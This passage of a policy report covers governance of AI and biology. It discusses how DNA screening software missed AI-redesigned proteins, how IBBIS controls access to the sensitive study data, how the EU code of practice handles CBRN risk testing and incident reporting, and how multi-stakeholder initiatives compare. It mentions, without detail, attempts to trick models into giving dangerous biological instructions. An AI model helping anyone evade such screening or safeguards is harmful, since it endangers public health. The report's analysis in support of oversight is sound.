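| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Would be law, with audits and fines | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |

### The weakness disclosed in 2025

All these rules assume that the software can recognise a dangerous sequence. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed in *Science* that the software could miss harmful proteins redesigned by AI. The team worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

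Before publishing, Microsoft alerted the American government and the developers of screening software. It took this approach from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually gives its makers time to fix it before telling the public.

The repair required competitors to work together. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience and Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell to many of the same customers, were among the paper's co-authors, as were developers of several screening tools and Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS. The group developed updates and got them to suppliers before the paper appeared. No company had much to gain by keeping a fix to itself, because an attack using DNA from any one of them would have damaged them all. It probably also helped that the IGSC had brought Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and others together for years.

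The updates greatly improved detection, but Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests the updated tools still varied in how well they recognised redesigned sequences. The updates also did nothing about suppliers that don't screen orders, because those suppliers have no screening software to update.

Other scientists needed the research's data and code to check the results and build better tools, but an attacker could have used the same material. *Science* agreed to publish the paper without the most sensitive parts, and IBBIS took charge of access to them.

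Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data and code for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they could be. The arrangement provides for releasing material once it is no longer sensitive, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. It resembles NTI's managed access to AI models, except that an outside body makes the decisions instead of the developer.

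### Whether a private body should control the data

Giving the decision to IBBIS has advantages over leaving it with Microsoft, because a company might be tempted to refuse a critic who wanted to test its findings or a competitor who wanted to build on them. IBBIS also has screening specialists, unlike a journal.

A government agency would have more democratic authority, but scientists abroad might not trust an American agency with their names and research plans, a concern that NTI's interviewees raised about a platform for AI models. Government policy can also change. The 2024 framework weakened after one election, and NIST's duties under its replacement depend on funding from Congress. An independent foundation with secure funding might be more reliable at looking after this material for the many years required.

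IBBIS lacks a public mandate. No legislature chose it, and the public cannot vote out the experts who review requests. It also works in the field it oversees. It produces the Common Mechanism, and one of its staff helped write the paper, so it may have to judge requests from people who want to build a rival tool or expose a fault in its own. Even if IBBIS would decide fairly, applicants need some way to appeal a refusal to someone with no connection to it.

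The present arrangement is reasonable for the data from a single paper, because a scientist who is wrongly refused loses the chance to repeat one study, while one who is wrongly approved could leak material that nobody can get back. If other journals started sending their sensitive data to IBBIS too, it would be deciding who could work in a whole area of research. It should then at least publish its criteria, report how many people it refuses and from which countries, and let outsiders review its decisions.

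According to the newsletter The Counterfactual, the Senate bill S. 3741 would provide for a system to detect suspicious orders that a customer has split among suppliers. Either the commerce secretary or "an independent organization designated by the Secretary" could maintain it. An independent organisation would see orders from competing companies, so it would hold far more commercially sensitive information than IBBIS does now. It would also have a public mandate, which IBBIS lacks. But that mandate would come from the American government, so a Chinese or European supplier might hesitate to share its customers' orders.

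## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would cover the DNA that a customer orders. The EU's AI Act already covers an earlier step, the help someone could get from a general-purpose AI model. Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent experts used comments from about 1,000 participants to write a code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. By signing the code, most of the leading Western AI developers have promised to assess their most advanced models for the risk of biological attacks and accidents.

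### The law behind the code

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause widespread damage, for instance to public health or security. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

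The articles do not specify how much testing is enough. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that technical standards usually supply such details in EU product law, and the drafters described the code as a bridge until standards for these models exist. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use its adherence to the code to show that it complies with the act, though this is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance some other way.

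### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office, a new unit of the European Commission, convened the process. It chose 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies manage risk internally. It selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome, and for a balance of gender and geography. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement.

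Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400.

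The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They received 354 replies and published a second draft on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about a month late, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. The act set a deadline of 2 May for the finished code, but the experts published the final text on 10 July.

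Participants could comment but not vote, and the chairs and vice-chairs decided the wording. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to judge whether the code was adequate, and on 1 August they confirmed that it was. If they had rejected it, the act would have allowed the Commission to write compulsory common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to accept a code they disliked.

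Nobody outside the Commission can establish how many participants had biosecurity expertise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings. Each working group dealt with a stage of risk management rather than a particular danger, so biology had no group of its own. The published criteria for choosing the chairs do not mention biology.

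### What companies must do about biological risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats biology as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first draft covered only CBRN weapons attacks, but the final text covers "attacks or accidents", so it applies to a hobbyist's mistake as well as a terrorist's plan. GovAI recommends this broader approach.

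Signatories must work out how their model could contribute to such an event. They then define measurable levels of ability, called risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might begin where novices using the model plan laboratory work much better than novices with only the internet. Each company chooses and justifies its own tiers, describes the safeguards it would need at each one, and estimates when one of its models will reach the next.

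The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for companies to define tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The final text has no such scale, so two companies could get the same result on a virology test and decide differently about whether to release a model. NTI and Concordia AI's group on evaluation practice is also studying this problem.

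The code lets companies set their own tiers, as some were already doing. The drafters drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading developers promised in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, judged that the third draft relied largely on companies' existing practices and promises. It thought the code would be more useful for showing compliance than for raising standards. Putting these practices in a code still has some value, because a signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework and send any update within five working days. A company that loosened its biological thresholds would therefore have to report the change.

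The rules on testing are more demanding. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, using similar software and tools. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They need suitable expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The experts suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most tests.

A company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and giving access only to vetted users, as in NTI's framework. Safeguards must withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model. The preamble encourages companies to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

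Under the code, companies must protect unpublished model weights from their own staff and from outside thieves. Their security must at least withstand an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. Some governments could mount far stronger attacks, and companies decide for themselves whether to prepare for those.

The code gives a company five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of its model's weights, ten days to report a death to which its model contributed, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Ten days is a long time in a deliberate outbreak, when health officials would want to know at once what the attacker had asked the model.

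The definition of a serious incident is a bigger weakness for biosecurity because it requires actual harm. If someone seeks help to make a pathogen more dangerous and fails, the company may have to revise its risk assessment, but it does not have to file an incident report. Cases like the five that Anthropic disclosed might never reach the AI Office as incidents, although the office could learn from them what attackers are trying to do.

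### How the rule on outside testing changed

The experts rewrote the requirement for independent testing several times. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained the broadest version but did not define "sufficient" testing.

| Version | Outside testing before release | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office | No specific exceptions |
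| Second draft, December 2024 | Required in specified cases | Show that it looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, with exceptions | Harder than in the second draft, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required for each systemic risk, including CBRN | Show that the model is no riskier than one already accepted, or that an early search found no qualified evaluator |

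According to the second draft, developers argued that there were still too few qualified assessors, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The experts responded by listing the cases in which a company needed an assessor and defining who was qualified. They also clarified that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations, provided it recorded the disagreement.

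Industry bodies still called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", as Slaughter and May reported, but the experts kept them. Under the final text, a company that cannot find an evaluator is exempt only if it started looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The other exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the accepted one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A company's most capable new model, the one most likely to create a new biological risk, should rarely qualify.

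Developers got more of what they wanted on timing. In the first draft, companies had to send the AI Office their safety report before deciding to release a model. Developers feared this implied they needed approval, so the second draft asked for the report by the time of release. The final text lets a company send the full report up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The office may therefore receive the complete evidence on biological risk only after the public has started using the model, which would be too late if people had already downloaded the model's weights.

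Testing also continues after release. Signatories must give suitable outside researchers free access, including to a version with few safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted. They cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days unless publishing would materially increase the risk, as it could if the findings included a reliable way to extract dangerous biological instructions.

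### Who had access to the drafters

Model developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, were reportedly invited, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Other participants could not attend, and people involved in the process said they never received the promised minutes.

Civil society groups had less chance to speak. At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, they heard then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without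 Borders withdrew from the process.

Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies later had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process also had ties to developers. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' written comments, which could have given them some influence over what the chairs read. There is no evidence that they distorted anything.

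Companies had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but the developers had more direct contact with the people writing the code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU also objected in a letter to the Commission.

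The Commission had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the group published its findings in April 2025. The chairs had written in the second draft that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" but had little time. The Commission was more accommodating in its reply to the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised them that the code would not create "any extra burden".

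The case for some separate meetings was reasonable, because the chairs needed to know what developers could do in practice, and a code that no developer signed would have achieved little. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations on AI and biology, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the act had not required the Commission to include civil society. But the Commission could have published minutes and held the civil society workshop months earlier without losing the developers' advice.

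The clearest sign that companies influenced the text concerns discrimination rather than biology. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be removed from the risks every signatory must assess, and the third draft made the change. Lobbying may not be the only explanation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' stated reason was that a model's developer cannot know all the ways other companies will use it.

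CBRN risk was on the mandatory list from the first draft to the last. Someone from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but much less than they resisted the copyright rules. The best-known complaints from civil society also concerned other issues, namely authors, journalism and fundamental rights. Biosecurity may have stayed on the list partly because few participants had a reason to oppose it, though that also meant fewer people argued over the details.

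### Signatures and enforcement

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories on the list are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may not apply. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

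xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the provisions on biological risk but must show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation. Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, but it can propose its own method, which the AI Office would have to evaluate separately.

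Signing the code has practical benefits. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, which gives them a regular channel to the regulator. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

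The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but the act did not let the Commission fine these companies until August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, which was too short a time to show how strictly it would use that power.

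Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the biological provisions work. Companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of what a model can do in virology could itself be an information hazard. But it leaves most of the checking to the AI Office, which will need its own biologists to judge whether the assessments are sound.

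### Biological models outside the code

The safety chapter covers very few models. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited an Epoch AI estimate that about 25 models would qualify, while the drafters expected the rules to apply to five to 15 companies at any time. By comparison, Epoch AI's survey of biological AI models included more than 1,000.

Most of those specialised models fall outside the chapter because it applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, so it would not normally qualify however much computing power its developers used. Protein-design tools usually fall outside for the same reason. The AI Act also exempts models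 developed and used solely for scientific research.

The code covers some biological uses. If a company takes a general-purpose model with systemic risk and adapts it for biology, it must still include the adapted version in its assessment. Signatories must also consider the software that people might connect to a model, including other AI models. An AI company whose agent can operate a protein-design program must therefore test what the two can do together. A university that made the program would have no duties under the code, and anyone who can run the program without the agent avoids the company's safeguards.

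## How the cases compare and which problems recur

The seven efforts to write rules differ in who could take part, who could decide and whether anyone checks the result.

| Effort | Convener and funder | Participants | Who decides | Who sees sensitive information | What binds whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty and BWC protocol | Governments | Diplomats; chemical companies advised early, drug companies had less say | States; by consensus in the protocol talks | Inspectors, within limits agreed with the site | Chemical treaty binds members; protocol failed | International inspectors for chemicals; nobody for biology |
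| BWC scientific advisory body | BWC members | Diplomats; companies and NGOs at side events | States, by consensus | Experts would meet in private | Advice would bind nobody | Nobody |
| Tianjin guidelines and unofficial dialogues | Universities, think tanks and charities | Scientists and former officials | Drafters and endorsers | Published texts leave it out | Nothing | Nobody |
| AIxBio Global Forum and managed access | NTI; Sentinel Bio paid for the framework | Biosecurity specialists, scientists, a few company staff | The framework's two authors | Users whom developers have vetted | Nothing | Developers check users; nobody checks developers |
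| Protein designers' commitments and data levels | Scientists; charities supported several authors | Mainly researchers | Signatories for themselves; Congress for the data levels | Approved researchers, under the data levels | Promises now; American law if Congress agrees | Nobody now; a new board if Congress agrees |
| DNA screening | Suppliers, then governments and IBBIS | Suppliers, software developers, officials | Consortium members; governments | Applicants whom IBBIS approves, for one study's data | Protocol for members; funding rules for American scientists | NIST tests; scientists can lose funding |
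| EU code of practice | European Commission | About 1,000 commenters; developers had extra meetings | 13 experts, then EU institutions | AI Office; the public gets summaries | The AI Act, whether or not a company signs | AI Office, which can impose fines |

The strongest checks in biology cover fairly small groups, namely federally funded American scientists and companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Nobody enforces the texts meant for everyone, such as the Tianjin guidelines.

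### A small circle of organisations

Many organisations appear in several of these efforts. Fourteen organisations endorsed INHR's December 2025 recommendations, and five of them also have someone on NTI's published list of forum members. There are also links through funding, staff and joint projects.

| Organisation or person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | Paid for NTI's managed access framework; has a staff member in the forum; endorsed INHR's recommendations; works with CEPI; funded Epoch AI's surveys of safeguards |
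| IBBIS | Began as an NTI project; has a staff member in the forum; endorsed INHR's recommendations; controls data from Microsoft's screening study |
| Tianjin University's biosafety centre | Helped write the Tianjin guidelines; has a staff member in the forum; endorsed INHR's recommendations |
| Concordia AI | Has a staff member in the forum; endorsed INHR's recommendations; set up the group on AI evaluations with NTI |
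| RAND | Has a staff member in the forum; ran a workshop with NTI; is studying how someone could misuse CEPI's engine |
| Sarah Carter | Helped draft the protein designers' commitments; co-wrote NTI's framework; advises CEPI |

Some of the cases also share funders. Founders Pledge supported both IBBIS and INHR's military AI dialogue. Open Philanthropy supported several of the researchers who wrote the paper on data levels. It also funded NTI's exercise on AI and biology, which Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) say in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* could not have happened without that support.

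This overlap has advantages, because few people understand both virology and AI, and those who move between projects bring what they have learned. Carter and Olsen write that CEPI's biosecurity practices will build on the protein designers' 2024 statement, and it probably helped that Carter had worked on both. The statement's voluntary promises could therefore influence a system that vaccine developers use around the world.

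The disadvantage is that several endorsements may represent only one line of thought. Sentinel Bio paid for surveys that found few safeguards on biological AI models and for a framework that proposes such safeguards. It also has its own research programme on where to control access to laboratory services and equipment. According to MATS's *Janika Schmitt*, a description of research placements connected with the programme, the findings will "directly shape Sentinel's grantmaking strategy". It makes sense for a charity to investigate a problem before spending money on it, but a researcher who thinks access controls do more harm than good may struggle to get funding from Sentinel.

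None of this shows that the surveys or the framework are wrong. The people involved also don't all belong to one group, since nine of INHR's endorsers are not on the forum's published list, and the forum includes people from Google DeepMind and Twist Bioscience. Most of the documents name their funders, and Carter and Butchello also name the six experts who gave substantive feedback on their report. But one of those experts advises NTI and another belongs to its forum. A better test would be to pay a few likely critics, such as a developer who releases models openly or a virologist at a poorly funded public laboratory, to look for faults.

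### What experts from different sectors agreed on

Several research teams have asked people in different sectors what rules they want. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, learning the group's views between rounds. The team approached 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 took part. It interviewed these 13 in February 2024, then ran two surveys, which 12 people answered, and two online workshops. The panel included public health and military scientists, a co-founder of the IGSC and a consultant representing both NTI and IBBIS.

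For yes-or-no questions, Sabra and colleagues required 80% agreement for a consensus, which meant at least ten of the 12 people who answered. The panel agreed that existing rules would not keep pace with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes. It also agreed that the weaknesses most likely to help someone make a weapon included low awareness of risk, poor training and inadequate checks on who may enter high-security laboratories. The experts ranked raising awareness as the most effective remedy but could not agree on how to do it.

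Some of the other agreement was weak. The team reported a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of answers fell within three neighbouring points on a scale, usually a five-point one. A panel split evenly between "low", "moderate" and "high" would have qualified. The workshop produced only rough recommendations, and the researchers wrote the detailed versions afterwards, including a plan for regional centres in bodies such as the EU and the African Union. The panel's consensus therefore doesn't cover everything in the published framework.

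Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Biosciences*, interviewed ten times as many people, 130 in total, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The group included 43 people in industry, 41 academics, 29 government staff and 17 people in policy organisations. Of those interviewed, 76% considered the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer governance standards. All the institutions the paper names as examples are American.

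Opinions about DNA screening varied much more. Overall, 47% of interviewees doubted the current tools, which compare an order with known sequences. The figure was 82% among policy specialists and 59% among academics, which implies that only about a third of the industry and government interviewees had such doubts. Some of those in industry sell DNA or screening software, so they may know the tools better than the academics do or have a reason to defend them.

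Zhang and colleagues probably reversed one of their statistics. They report that 91.8% of the people who considered misuse urgent also found screening inadequate. That would be about 90 people, but only about 61 of the 130 doubted screening at all. The percentage fits if 56 of those 61 considered misuse urgent. Doubts about screening and concern about AI would still go together, but many people worried about AI would not doubt screening.

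RAND and NTI's workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025 was smaller and quicker. About 25 experts completed questionnaires in advance, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and cooperation. RAND lists eight actions they proposed, including common safety standards, better measurement of risk and controlled environments for testing AI. RAND says the participants came from "advanced industrial economies". In their own summary, RAND and NTI reported that participants found their partnership valuable.

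Another discussion, in Washington that June, brought together more than 50 people from universities, companies and government, including staff from two congressional offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that many of them thought several layers of defence could reduce the risk now, even though nobody could measure that risk well. The federation then drew up its own policy options, which it said the participants had not necessarily endorsed.

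People in all four groups wanted rules or tests that could keep up with the technology. This is weak evidence about what biologists or AI developers in general think, because conveners chose whom to invite, and people who study a danger for a living are more likely to consider it urgent. It is also easier to agree that governance should improve than to accept a particular restriction.

Small samples are more useful for finding practical problems. Academics told Zhang and colleagues that they did not want software to delay authorised Ebola researchers who order Ebola material. Investigators at agencies such as the FBI wanted tools that show how certain a match is. A designer can use either comment without knowing how many others share it. But someone has to test a safeguard to find out whether it works, as researchers did when they ordered influenza fragments from DNA suppliers.

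### Accidents and the choice of participants

The experts on the Delphi panel worried most about naturally occurring pathogens, which scored 54 points, followed by the accidental release of a natural pathogen, with 42. The deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen came last, with 31, even though the field concentrates on engineered weapons.

GovAI's argument that AI governance neglects accidents fits this ranking. It proposes four first steps:

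- Users of the riskiest biological AI models should have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, grant-makers and investors should consider biosafety before they commit money.
- Automated laboratories should have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

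The neglect of accidents is probably due in part to who takes part. The molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975 worried about their own experiments, whereas an arms-control specialist is more likely to think first of an attacker. NTI, which also works on nuclear weapons, says its forum's technical groups are meant to reduce the risk that someone will misuse AI and biology. Funders also influence the scope. Severance and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for supporting NTI's work on "global catastrophic biological risks", a category that excludes most laboratory accidents. INHR's recommendations are similarly limited.

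A specialist in laboratory safety might have improved some of these texts. Safety officers try to learn from near misses, but the EU code requires an incident report only after actual harm. GovAI's proposed registry would record both near misses and actual harm, so it would include a hobbyist who nearly infected himself.

The case for concentrating on attacks is reasonable. GovAI accepts that accidents are usually less severe, and it does not want biosafety to replace measures against weapons. The Delphi panel also agreed that the biosafety laws of 2024 were sufficient. But those laws work best in established institutions, and GovAI is concerned about newcomers outside them. Widening a framework's scope can be simple if somebody raises the matter in time. The EU's drafters widened theirs by changing "attacks" to "attacks or accidents".

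### Evidence from other industries

Companies and campaigners have been writing rules together in other industries since the 1990s. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, such as Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council. The research began at Harvard Law School in 2010 and included interviews with hundreds of people and analysis of more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' procedures.

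MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed to protect people from abuse by companies. Most of the initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and some factories collapsed or caught fire after auditors had checked them. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect. Many instead presented their growth as success, such as the number of factories they had audited. MSI Integrity did find the initiatives useful for building trust, trying out ideas and learning.

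Bennett Freeman, a former American official, replied in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He had led the creation of one such initiative, co-founded another and sat on the boards of two more, so he was defending his own work. Freeman argued that the founders meant to supplement governments where they could not or would not act, not to replace them. He conceded that it was hard to show that the initiatives had prevented abuses, and that too few people from poorer countries had helped to start them, but he wanted to reform the initiatives rather than abandon them.

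The two sides disagree less than the title of MSI Integrity's report suggests. Both want governments to regulate companies as well, and both think talks between companies and their critics can be useful. They differ mainly on whether a voluntary body can hold its own members to account. Freeman says the four bodies he knows have well-developed ways to do so. MSI Integrity found that when a member disputed a complaint, the process often became slow and indecisive, and that some members left when asked to put things right.

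Academic research doesn't settle the argument. De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019) reviewed 293 articles on sustainability initiatives and found three main themes: how people create and govern an initiative, how it becomes established, and what impact it has. *Stakeholder Perceptions of the Environmental Effectiveness of Multi-stakeholder Initiatives* (2018), a study of palm oil, soy, cotton and timber schemes, describes a "significant gap" in knowledge of how well they work. The gap is wider in biosecurity, where there is plenty of information about who wrote the rules, some about who adopted them, and very little about whether they have made an attack or accident less likely.

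These findings may not fully apply to biology. None of the industry-specific initiatives that MSI Integrity studied was in health care. Most initiatives of this kind also try to change how companies behave. Brockmyer and Fox's *Assessing the Evidence* identifies only a handful aimed at governments, which are potentially the most capable makers of biological weapons. It is also harder to tell whether a biosecurity safeguard works, because nobody can report a prevented attack as a farm worker can report unpaid wages.

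Biosecurity seems to compare poorly with the 40 initiatives, all of which had some way, however weak, of assuring outsiders that members followed the standards. Nobody audits the protein designers, and the IGSC did not retest its members after they joined.

### Poorer countries and smaller groups

MSI Integrity found that, among initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making bodies, 98% included both industry and civil society but only 13% included people from the affected populations. Campaign groups could not fully represent those people. The groups often had little money, especially those from poorer countries, and the procedures were technical and slow. Some standards also required farms and factories in poorer countries to pay for certification, but required little of the powerful brands that bought from them.

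The people affected by biosecurity efforts, including scientists who cannot get access to a model and patients who need a vaccine, have had little say in several of them. Nobody in Africa is on the list of contributors to NTI's framework or the list of protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments, though NTI's forum has African members. INHR's 14 endorsers include only one with a base in Africa, a trade and development centre in Guinea and Switzerland.

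Conveners sometimes keep the invitation list narrow because the companies with the most capable AI models are in a few countries and a small group can reach agreement sooner. But access rules affect people everywhere, and those who design them in Washington or London may not know which documents a laboratory in Lagos can provide.

Invitations don't help much if people can't afford to attend. Even with sponsored experts at the August 2026 BWC session, small delegations could not follow several negotiations at once. Funding for permanent staff would help them more than further travel sponsorship. Holding fewer meetings in parallel would also help more, and would take extra time but no extra money.

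The people affected also need a share in the decisions. Participants at CEPI's Nairobi workshop asked for representative oversight of access to its vaccine engine, and Carter and Olsen say that CEPI is already developing its approach. CEPI will have gone further than most of the initiatives in MSI Integrity's study if it gives African health officials seats on the body that handles refusals, rather than only consulting them on the criteria.

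### Secrecy and accountability

Biosecurity specialists sometimes have good reasons to keep information secret. The Delphi panel developed a scenario for an attack with a virus, and Sabra and colleagues withheld the results because they might be an information hazard.

But organisations also keep quiet about things that could not help an attacker. MSI Integrity found that, of the initiatives it reviewed that monitor their members, only half published their monitoring reports online. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled. These initiatives dealt with products like coffee, timber and clothing, so their secrecy had nothing to do with weapons. Biosecurity organisations have the same wish to avoid embarrassment, and they can much more plausibly cite security as their reason for secrecy.

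Participants at the Washington discussion suggested that developers and evaluators publish the general findings of AI tests, so that the public could hold them to account, and share the sensitive details only with selected people. This is sensible if at least some of those people are independent of the developer, because otherwise the public has to trust the developer's own summary.

Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse shows how difficult the first channel can be. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, writes that one case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. He thinks readers will conclude either that AI has made weapons frighteningly easy to build or that the safeguards worked. They need to know what the model could and could not have helped the researcher do. A full answer might be dangerous to publish,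 but an independent assessor could read the evidence and say publicly whether the help went beyond what a skilled biologist could find elsewhere.

A convener can more safely publish much of what outsiders need, including who paid for a project, what kinds of organisations took part and how its members reached a decision. Publishing participants' names is harder, because Chinese and American specialists in a group like NTI's on AI evaluations may speak more freely if nobody knows they were there. If they agree, the group could still list their institutions after its work has finished.

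### Vetoes and voluntary rules

If a rule needs every government's agreement, the most reluctant government can hold it up. The experts in Paris recommended flexible "coalitions of the willing", which go ahead without the reluctant. Such groups can start quickly, as the DNA suppliers did in 2009, but the people who decline to join may be the ones who most need a rule.

This is harder because biological AI tools are developed in many countries. A RAND Europe survey, described in a presentation from the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore (ACHS, 2026), examined 57 of the most advanced tools, which came from 24 countries. It recommended action on nearly a quarter of them, mostly open-source tools. A coalition of a few governments and companies would probably miss some of these tools, and anyone could already have copied the open-source ones.

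The United States still relies heavily on companies' willingness to adopt safeguards, which Harvard's Belfer Center describes as mostly voluntary for the most advanced AI models. On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi, who sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, objects that the companies will largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

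MSI Integrity warns that a voluntary scheme can make people think a problem has been dealt with. It wants governments to treat such a scheme as a sign that a law is missing. DNA screening partly supports this, because American guidance stayed voluntary for well over a decade.

But the same history shows that voluntary rules can build support for a law if members bear a real cost and want their competitors to share it. Companies are unlikely to demand a law if an accord commits them only to what they already do.

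The EU combined the two more quickly by backing its voluntary code with a legal duty. Drafters could therefore listen to companies without giving any of them a veto. But governments can do this only within their own jurisdictions, and no legislature can impose such a duty on states, so the BWC's slow consensus remains hard to replace for states' own weapons programmes.

### Slow procedure and fast technology

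One participant in the Washington discussion gave an example of delay. Research that was shaping policy on AI and biology in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had used AI models from 2022, so officials were learning about systems that were three years old.

Studies of the problem have the same difficulty. Sabra and colleagues surveyed their panel in 2024 and published the results in April 2026, by which time AI could do much more. The summary of the Paris workshop and the report on the Washington discussion each took seven months to appear. Careful review takes time, and a rushed assessment can be worse than an old one, but governments should not assume that a recent publication describes current models.

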